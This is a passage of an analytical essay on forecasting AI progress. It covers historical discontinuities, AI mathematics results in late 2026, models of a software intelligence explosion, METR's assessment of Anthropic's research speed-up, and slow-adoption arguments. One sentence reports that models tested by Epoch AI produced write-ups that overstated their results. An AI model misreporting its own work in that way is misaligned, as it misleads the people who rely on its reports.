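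The precision of such figures is misleading. The same collection lists Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, as a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of a message across the Atlantic, but the trend before 1493 is hard to determine.

Several of the largest jumps came from switching to a different physical principle, as when electricity replaced ships for carrying messages and nuclear fission replaced chemical reactions in bombs. Others came from a decision to build on a new scale. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far bigger than any ship before it, although its builders relied largely on known methods. Both causes have counterparts in AI, where a company might find a new training method or spend ten times as much on one training run. Grace lists reasons some people expect a jump in AI: software seems open to groundbreaking insights, nobody has to build a factory to use a new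 algorithm, and the ingredients of intelligence may be simple.

The record partly supports Christiano. Few people were competing to build the largest possible ship, so a jump in ship size isn't surprising. But the biggest jump was in explosives, even though armies had wanted better ones for centuries.

The rate of ten large jumps in 37 trends, about one in four, is a bad estimate of the chance of a large jump in a new technology. The trends are not a random sample. AI Impacts offered between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples of abrupt progress, as Discover reported, so people had a reason to submit trends with jumps. This makes jumps look more common than they are. The trends also cover long periods. If they covered a hundred years each on average (a figure chosen only for illustration), ten jumps would mean one per 370 years of a single trend. An observer who followed eleven such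 trends for a decade should then expect about 0.3 large jumps, so seeing none would be no surprise and would be very weak evidence about the following decade.

A bigger problem with measuring jumps in years is that AI improves so much in a single year. A tenfold improvement is a jump of 231 years (ln 10/ln 1.01) in a field that improves by 1% a year, but less than seven years in a field that improves by 40% a year, which is below the survey's ten-year threshold. METR's time horizon now grows about tenfold every year, so a ten-year jump from 27 hours would take it to 270 billion hours. AI could go through an intelligence explosion without a discontinuity of that size, so the lack of one so far is not very reassuring.

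### The mathematics of October 2026

The mathematics results of autumn 2026 are the best recent test case for the four questions. On the evening of 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. The next morning, Lance Fortnow, a specialist in the theory of computation, wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that his field had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

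On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic published its own refutation within about a day. The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which involves *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the rules. With ten switches there are about a thousand settings, and every further switch doubles the number. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT must also grow exponentially, meaning that there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm needs about 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case.

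Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a less important factor, as

2^(O(*n* log log *n*/√(log *n*)))

The exponent still grows, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, so the hypothesis is false. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems, such as finding a large group of mutual friends in a network, are hard. Those problems may still be hard, but the hypothesis no longer supports that conclusion.

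The curve jumped in theory, but nothing changed in practice. Earlier researchers had reduced the number of steps to roughly 1.3^*n*, and lowering the 1.3 further could never have produced the new formula. But with logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the new formula's exponent falls to half of *n* only when *n* reaches 2^256, or about 10^77 switches. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the details of the paper that the better version of the algorithm tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131071 switches or rules, which is more than any computer could store.

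Another of the October results, on multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers, allows a calculation like those of AI Impacts. The method taught in school takes about *n*³ steps. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.807 in 1969. It had fallen to 2.3755 by 1990 and to 2.3713 by 2024, and OpenAI's model brought it to 2.25. The size of that jump in years depends heavily on which trend it is compared with. At the pace of 1990 to 2024, that improvement would have taken about a thousand years, which would put it among the survey's large discontinuities. At the average pace since 1969, it would have taken about fifteen.

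These are curves of mathematical results, though, and a jump in results doesn't require a jump in the ability that produced them. Fortnow noted that OpenAI's system had solved under 10% of the problems it tried, so it must have tried more than 3,720. Suppose there were 4,000, all equally hard, and that the log-odds of success had been rising by 2 a year, roughly the pace that METR's time horizons imply for its own tasks. A system that solves 372 of them now would have solved about 55 a year earlier and about 7 the year before that. Perfectly steady improvement would have gone from a handful of solutions to hundreds in two years, and releasing them all on one evening would have made it look like a leap. (The dates in the file names of three of the manuscripts run from 23 September to 2 October, so even the 24 hours describe the release and not the work.)

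Progress in the months before October also looks more gradual than sudden. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these points lie where the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) described a computer-checked version of the theorem's proof, which Claude wrote in 11 days with little help. A computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem appeared the same month. The limited evidence from the indices also fits this pattern. November's public models were about five months ahead of trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is fast but far short of a thousand years.

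On balance, a fast rise that crossed a threshold explains the evidence better than a sudden jump in ability. But outsiders can't rule out a jump, because the models that did the work were internal and neither company has published how earlier models did on the same problems. Rerunning the 4,000 problems on a later system would help distinguish the two explanations. If progress is steady, a system one year further along should solve around 1,700 of them. If October's result was a one-off, limited to the problems that happened to suit AI, that system should solve only a few more than 372.

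It is clearer that no single project had pulled far ahead. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input, after writing 14 million tokens. OpenAI's paper is dated 25 October. The two companies worked independently and reached the same result within days of each other, as Hanson's side of the 2008 debate would predict, although both seem to have been well ahead of everyone else.

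Even people who had thought about the subject for years were surprised. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from being able to fill in the details of his informal proofs and check them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he admits he failed to imagine that in less than five years AI would find the proofs itself.

### Could an index have foretold it?

An index such as Epoch AI's estimates a test's difficulty from the scores of models that have already taken it. No model has scored above zero on an unsolved problem, so the scores show only that the problem is harder than any solved so far, not whether it is slightly or far beyond current models.

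Matt von Hippel, a physicist turned science writer, observes in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) that nobody quite knows how hard an idea is to find until somebody finds it. When he wanted to test AI for himself, he therefore challenged AI companies with a very large calculation in particle physics, where researchers knew in principle what to do and could judge how much work it would take. Claude managed it about a month later, but even a good estimate of the difficulty hadn't told him when that would happen.

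A model could refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis only because the hypothesis was false. If it had been true, no level of capability would have been enough. Before October nobody knew which was the case, so some of the surprise was about mathematics rather than AI.

Forecasting how many problems AI would solve would have been more realistic than forecasting which ones. If somebody had given the same few thousand open problems to every new model since 2024 and published the results, a rise from 7 solved problems to 55 would have been a strong warning that hundreds would follow. The main chart in the AI Index could not have been used this way, because it compares models with people, and nobody had solved these problems.

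It is still as hard as ever to predict whether AI will solve a particular problem. Anthropic wrote in August that it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It may have been right about those techniques, but a proof found with AI arrived in November. Fortnow says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, except in the case of P versus NP, which asks whether problems like 3-SAT can be solved efficiently. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he advises readers not to expect an AI solution to it soon.

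## Whether AI research by AI would break the trend

The gradualist argument also assumes that the process producing the progress will stay the same. Good's loop would change it, because each improvement in AI would speed up the search for the next one. Past test scores are a poor guide to how strong the loop would be, because it was hardly operating at the time.

### The condition for a software intelligence explosion

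In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research and development but the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed. Progress would then have to come from software alone, which includes training methods, data, model designs and ways of using a finished model. If that progress kept getting faster, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Hardware would probably keep growing in reality, so the assumption of fixed hardware makes this acceleration harder than it is likely to be.

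Better software speeds up research by letting the same computers run more AI researchers, or better ones. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. The table extends their two examples by one row.

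| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months taken | Papers needed, growing by half each time | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Progress speeds up whenever each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one before. If the work triples each time, progress slows down. If it grows by only 50%, infinitely many doublings would mathematically fit into the first eight months.

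Eth and Davidson express the condition with a number *r*, which is how many times software capacity doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Let *S* be software capacity and *R* the total effort so far. With fixed hardware, AI researchers add effort in proportion to *S*, so

*S* ∝ *R*^*r* and *R*′ ∝ *S*, which gives *S*′ ∝ *S*^(2 − 1/*r*)

If *r* is above 1, the exponent is also above 1, and growth runs away as in the earlier example of *x*′ = 0.1*x*². If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows down. In all three cases, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

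Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and if *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even in the slower case, software would improve about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare that to today's yearly progress from software and hardware together. Progress has no jumps in either case, so a long record without jumps is no evidence against the loop.

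### Estimates of *r*

People's research can provide an estimate of *r* before AI takes over, if one compares the growth in effort with the growth in efficiency. Forethought cites estimates by Epoch AI for several fields:

- 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4
- 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data
- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under constraints
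- 3.5 for programs that solve problems like 3-SAT

Most of these figures cover only efficiency. Eth and Davidson think that counting new capabilities might double them, and that counting improvements made after the main training might double them again, so their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, and AI researchers in this scenario would not.

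That range allows opposite outcomes. With an *r* of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, while with an *r* of 2, it takes about 0.7 times as long. The estimates also depend on how much past progress came from human researchers. Epoch AI measured effort in computer vision by the number of researchers. If growing computing power accounted for half of the doublings, the estimate of 1.4 would fall to 0.7. Eth and Davidson consider an explosion "at least decently likely" under their assumptions, and these estimates don't support a much stronger claim.

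### Limited computing power and training time

AI systems doing research would need computers to test their ideas, and a million of them sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But Eth and Davidson concede that some algorithms work only at large scale. Human researchers have regularly been able to experiment at new scales as computing power grew, and without that growth the easy discoveries might run out sooner.

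Training time is a separate limit. If a new model takes two months to train, there can be only six generations a year, however clever the researchers are. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut a two-month run to about three weeks and train a model with ten times as much effective computation. They could also improve models without retraining them from scratch. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. That seems reasonable if efficiency keeps improving, but the delay would be longest early on, when runs are still long.

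### How nine percentage points can mean a tenfold change

Before AI can do all of the research, it will do part of it and people will do the rest. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual pace, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. It assumes that the remaining work is indispensable.

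| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 1,000 |

A project that used to take 100 days still takes at least 10 if people have to do 10% of the work, but it can take as little as one day if they have to do only 1%. Increasing the share of the work that AI does from 90% to 99% therefore raises the maximum speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. The increase from 50% to 90% looks much bigger on a chart of that share, but it raises the maximum only from twofold to tenfold.

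Averaged over twenty tests, as in the earlier example, those nine points would shrink to less than half a point. This seriously weakens the gradualist argument, because the last few tasks could matter more than all the earlier ones and still look like the end of an ordinary curve.

But the middle column shows that if AI is only ten times as fast as people, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% less than doubles the pace. The share also refers to working time, not the number of tasks, so AI could take over 99 out of 100 tasks without much effect if the last one took up half of everybody's week.

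### The sceptics' reading of the same arithmetic

A sceptic can use the same table to argue that an explosion is a long way off. Developers automate the easiest work first, so the last 10% will probably be the hardest. Until they automate it, even infinitely fast AI can't speed up research more than tenfold. If the share left to people halves every year, the maximum speed-up doubles every year, which is fast but steady. This is a good argument if developers automate the remaining tasks one at a time, but it is weaker if one new general-purpose model can take over several at once.

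Some steps may also be impossible to automate. If waiting for experiments took up 20% of the time and nobody could shorten the wait, research could never go more than five times as fast. Research taste, the judgement about which questions are worth pursuing, may be another such step. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks and sometimes beat human experts, though choosing between two ideas is easier than having a good one. Chan and colleagues write that limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could dampen any acceleration, but they consider at least some speed-up plausible.

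In a post, Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's first paper on time horizons, applies the idea of a strict bottleneck to programming. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code needs its share of that work, free and instant coding can at most double their output. Teams can write more code than that by testing more ideas, but they may find good ones about as often as before.

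Economists often use a more flexible formula, in which research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. With the same computing power, a hundredfold increase in labour produces ten times as much research. Output has no maximum, but each further gain needs a much larger increase in labour. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about which of these formulas better describes AI research.

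### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

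The main calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

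METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That is important evidence against the sceptics, but outsiders can't check how METR looked for bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted the details.

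People are still essential to the research. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" there. The measured speed-up also applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it extends to messier work.

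Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Her estimate has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computation. If each had contributed half, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). She allows for a factor of two to three.
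2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. By the square-root formula, the researchers' labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, which is about four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as before.

Anthropic's staff say informally that they work about twelve times as fast with the company's internal models, which seems to agree with the tenfold estimate. But in May, METR (2026) warned that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The tenfold estimate also depends heavily on the square-root formula. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to do at least 90% of researchers' work to make them ten times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding about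 the most important parts of training, unless those parts take up little working time.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended stock market filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for a doubling, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

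### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of posts begun that year, responded to METR's assessment with a simpler explanation. The acceleration of 2024 is visible in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Perhaps each company got a single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's came later. If so, the industry hasn't doubled its pace twice, and a feedback loop isn't needed to explain the speedups.

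This fits the public scores well and would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for this, so outsiders can't judge how strongly it counts against a one-off boost. After a one-off boost, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If the loop is responsible instead, the rate itself should keep rising.

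Alternatively, a single model may have caused much of the change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, a larger family of Claude models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, which fits the data quite well. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could support a jump with no change in slope, but Anthropic's internal models rule that out.

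Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment largely at face value and asks what it implies for each part of the loop:

- Better models increased the amount of useful research labour more than he had expected.
- The extra labour roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of computing power. In his view this rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, but a shortage could still slow things down later.
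- Some of the speed-up came from progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which suggests that research effort pays off better than he had thought.

He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but considers an intelligence explosion only moderately more likely and "far from inevitable". The two forecasts can differ because automation could arrive early even if *r* is below 1.

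### Google DeepMind's steadier record

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

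This is good evidence for the sceptics. It shows that AI can write most of a company's code without visibly changing the pace of progress, as one would expect if coding isn't the bottleneck.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The company released new models between the October report and the interview, so both could be true. But the October report used an index and a count of code changes, while the interview gave no comparable measurement. An update of the October figures would be better evidence than either statement.

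### OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) reports the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models and proposes that developers use this measure to compare progress. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between when it predicts the next token, so lower is better.

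*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 and tested on part of its own code that it kept out of training. The logarithm of the models' perplexity on this code, where lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

However, the earlier rate was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used the computing power that had built up in the meantime. Spread over those two years as well, the improvement averages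 about 0.06 a year, less than three times the old rate. Progress would still be faster, but a feedback loop would not be needed to explain it.

The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI says there is little test data. The company has also changed how its models divide text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for this. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

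Pretraining loss also leaves out the effects of later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. The acceleration of 2024 was not visible in the loss, and the break in early 2026 was much smaller on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

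Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR staff have offered a hypothesis to explain this mismatch. They suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a better base model may not raise the final score in proportion.

### Can AI invent a new training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a direct test for Epoch AI. Owen and Bye chose a recent training technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They then asked models that had never seen the paper describing it to invent their own technique that worked as well. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

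GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and their prior knowledge of the method makes their results weaker evidence of invention.

This result supports the view that research taste is still a bottleneck. But it comes from a single task, and a published method is a demanding standard because it is one of the ideas that worked. Most human researchers would also fail to match a chosen paper within a fixed budget. The result is consistent with METR's assessment, since both findings roughly fit a situation in which AI greatly speeds up programming and experiments while people still supply the main ideas. However, it makes a fully automated loop unlikely with those two models.

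### Measures that would detect the loop earlier

When AI systems take over more of AI research, experiments get faster and software improves first, then models get better, and then benchmark scores rise. Benchmark averages therefore reflect the change late, and annual publication adds a further delay. For this reason, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, most of which measure the research process or human oversight of it. They also point out that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and include little about choosing research ideas.

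How researchers spend their time is probably the most informative of these metrics, because it measures the work that AI can't yet do. In the earlier example, as coverage rose from 90% to 99%, the human work needed for one project fell from 10 days to one. That tenfold drop would be obvious in a company's records, even if the nine-point rise in coverage were easy to overlook on a chart.

Chan and colleagues also suggest experiments that compare people and AI on the same research tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a related pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had an AI assistant, so the result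 measures progress between two models, not the total benefit of AI. Repeating the task with each new model would show whether that benefit is growing faster. But the task has a clear numerical goal, so it doesn't test research taste.

Other proposed metrics are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If a company spends a growing share of its money on computing rather than salaries, AI could be replacing researchers, or the company could be training larger models. Staff numbers could fall because of automation or a shortage of money. Records of which important decisions AI takes part in, and what it may do without permission, would help separate these explanations. If AI began to choose which experiments to run while staff numbers stayed level and progress accelerated, the feedback loop would be a much more likely cause than if only one of these things happened.

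Eth and Davidson recommend that companies also measure software efficiency continuously and share the results with trusted outsiders. They suggest that companies commit in advance not to exceed a maximum pace, such as five times the recent rate, without specific safeguards. Pretraining loss could be part of such a system, but companies might then concentrate on other ways to improve models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would not restrict improvements from reinforcement learning.

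Most of these data are private, and companies have commercial reasons not to publish them. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report them confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. They think outsiders can already estimate the number of researchers and the distribution of computing power from public sources, so an annual report card could begin tracking both without the companies' cooperation.

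## Whether slow adoption rescues the gradual view

Even if AI research speeds up sharply, its effects on everyone else could still be gradual, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. Unlike Hornigold's argument, this one includes no prediction about test scores, so faster progress at the frontier doesn't count directly against it.

The best-known version of the slow-adoption argument comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to do so. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, not that it is unimportant.

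### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four processes that people often lump together as "AI progress":

1. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns them into products and applications.
3. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product.
4. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, during which firms, professions and laws may have to adapt.

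In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an AI code editor as an example of a product and individuals who make simple apps with AI as an example of early adoption.

Each process has its own speed limit. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but it can't reorganise their workplaces. The limits are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

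An example in "AI as Normal Technology" shows why caution in adopting AI is reasonable. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and that input can't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the sepsis.

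### The electrification of factories

The main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul A. David. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who simply replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little.

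The large gains from electric motors came when manufacturers redesigned their factories around production lines. That also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how firms hired and trained them, and each industry had to experiment to find what worked. The motors were already available, so a chart of their quality would have been a poor guide to when factories would become more productive.

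### Exams and jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks measure progress in methods fairly well but are a poor guide to usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which tests knowledge of the law much more than the ability to practice it. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to score because there are clear right answers. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but that work is hard to score because good lawyers disagree about strategy.

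They conclude that the only sure way to measure usefulness is to build an application and try it out with professionals. The MIT FutureTech study partly does this, since experienced workers gave the ratings, but its prompts supplied all the information a real employee would have had to find.

### Why they reject a sudden explosion

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that sudden improvements in AI methods are "certainly possible". They reject the idea of sudden economic effects, because people still have to build products and organisations still have to change. They add that once a task is automated it becomes cheap and people move to work that machines can't yet do, so the goal of automating all valuable work keeps moving further away.

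They also doubt that AI research will suddenly accelerate. They expect AI's role in research to keep growing gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins, because AI developers already rely heavily on AI. More papers may not bring faster progress either, since researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when most of them neglected neural networks for decades.

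In September 2025 the two authors answered common misunderstandings in their newsletter, which is now also called AI as Normal Technology. They had noticed a surge of interest after GPT-5 disappointed many users, and found this strange because they claim that the effects will be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is therefore a reason to change one's mind about their claim. They also explained more plainly why self-improvement plays such a small part in the essay. In their view, the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

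In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. Elsewhere they write that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". Their forecast for society therefore depends more on what happens in AI research than their main argument suggests.

### What counts as using AI

The 2026 AI Index reports that 88% of organisations and nearly 53% of the population have adopted AI, and Stanford HAI describes AI as spreading "at historic speed". Both figures are high partly because they count very light use.

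| Measure | Result | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations, 2025 | 88% | The respondent's organisation uses AI in at least one business function |
| AI agents in organisations, 2025 | under 10% in nearly all functions | The organisation uses agents at scale in that function |
| US residents aged 18 to 64, three years after ChatGPT | 53% | The person uses generative AI |
| US population, second half of 2025 | 28.3% | Use as estimated by Microsoft |
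| US working hours, August 2024 | 0.5% to 3.5% | Hours in which people worked with generative AI |

The 88% comes from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. A company in which only the marketing department uses AI counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. For generative AI alone, Stanford HAI gives 79% in one part of the chapter and 70% in another. Agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, are much rarer. Even in IT and knowledge management, where organisations use them most, about two-thirds or more of respondents said they did not use them.

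The two population figures in Stanford HAI's summary, 53% and 28.3%, both describe Americans. The 53% comes from a survey of Americans, but it is easy to mistake for a global average because the summary gives it first and then ranks the United States 24th in the world at 28.3%. The figures differ because they were produced by different methods, and the gap between them is a fair measure of how uncertain "adoption" is.

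Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure adoption by hours of use. In the August 2024 study they cite, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was a quarter of the share of hours, or 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive. By Amdahl's law, output per hour would have risen by at most 3.6% even if AI had done all the work in those hours instantly. A huge improvement in capability can therefore have almost no visible effect on the economy until people use AI for more of their work.

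The later newsletter adds that "deployment is not diffusion". AI as Normal Technology reports that almost a year after OpenAI put reasoning models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, even though anyone with a subscription could have chosen these better models.

### Productivity in the whole economy

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Stanford HAI puts growth at 2.7% for 2025 and at an average of 1.4% for the previous decade. At 2.1% a year, output per hour would take 33 years to double.

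Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist on the AI Index's steering committee, suggests that the strong productivity growth of 2025 may be the start of a "J-curve", in which organisations first bear the costs of adopting a technology and see the larger gains later. If he is right, growth should rise further, so the 2.1% is weak evidence against his view. But productivity growth varies for many reasons besides AI, so neither the rise nor the fall measures what AI contributed.

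Studies of firms disagree too. Stanford HAI cites a study of 12,000 European companies in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%, and a survey of 6,000 executives who reported widespread adoption but minimal gains. Gains on single tasks are larger, such as 14% to 15% more issues resolved per hour in customer support. These gains can be real and still barely raise national productivity, because those tasks are a small part of all work.

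### METR's trials with programmers

Programming should be the easiest place to find an effect, because models are good at it and programmers adopted them early. In the first half of 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

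That result is out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In an update, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

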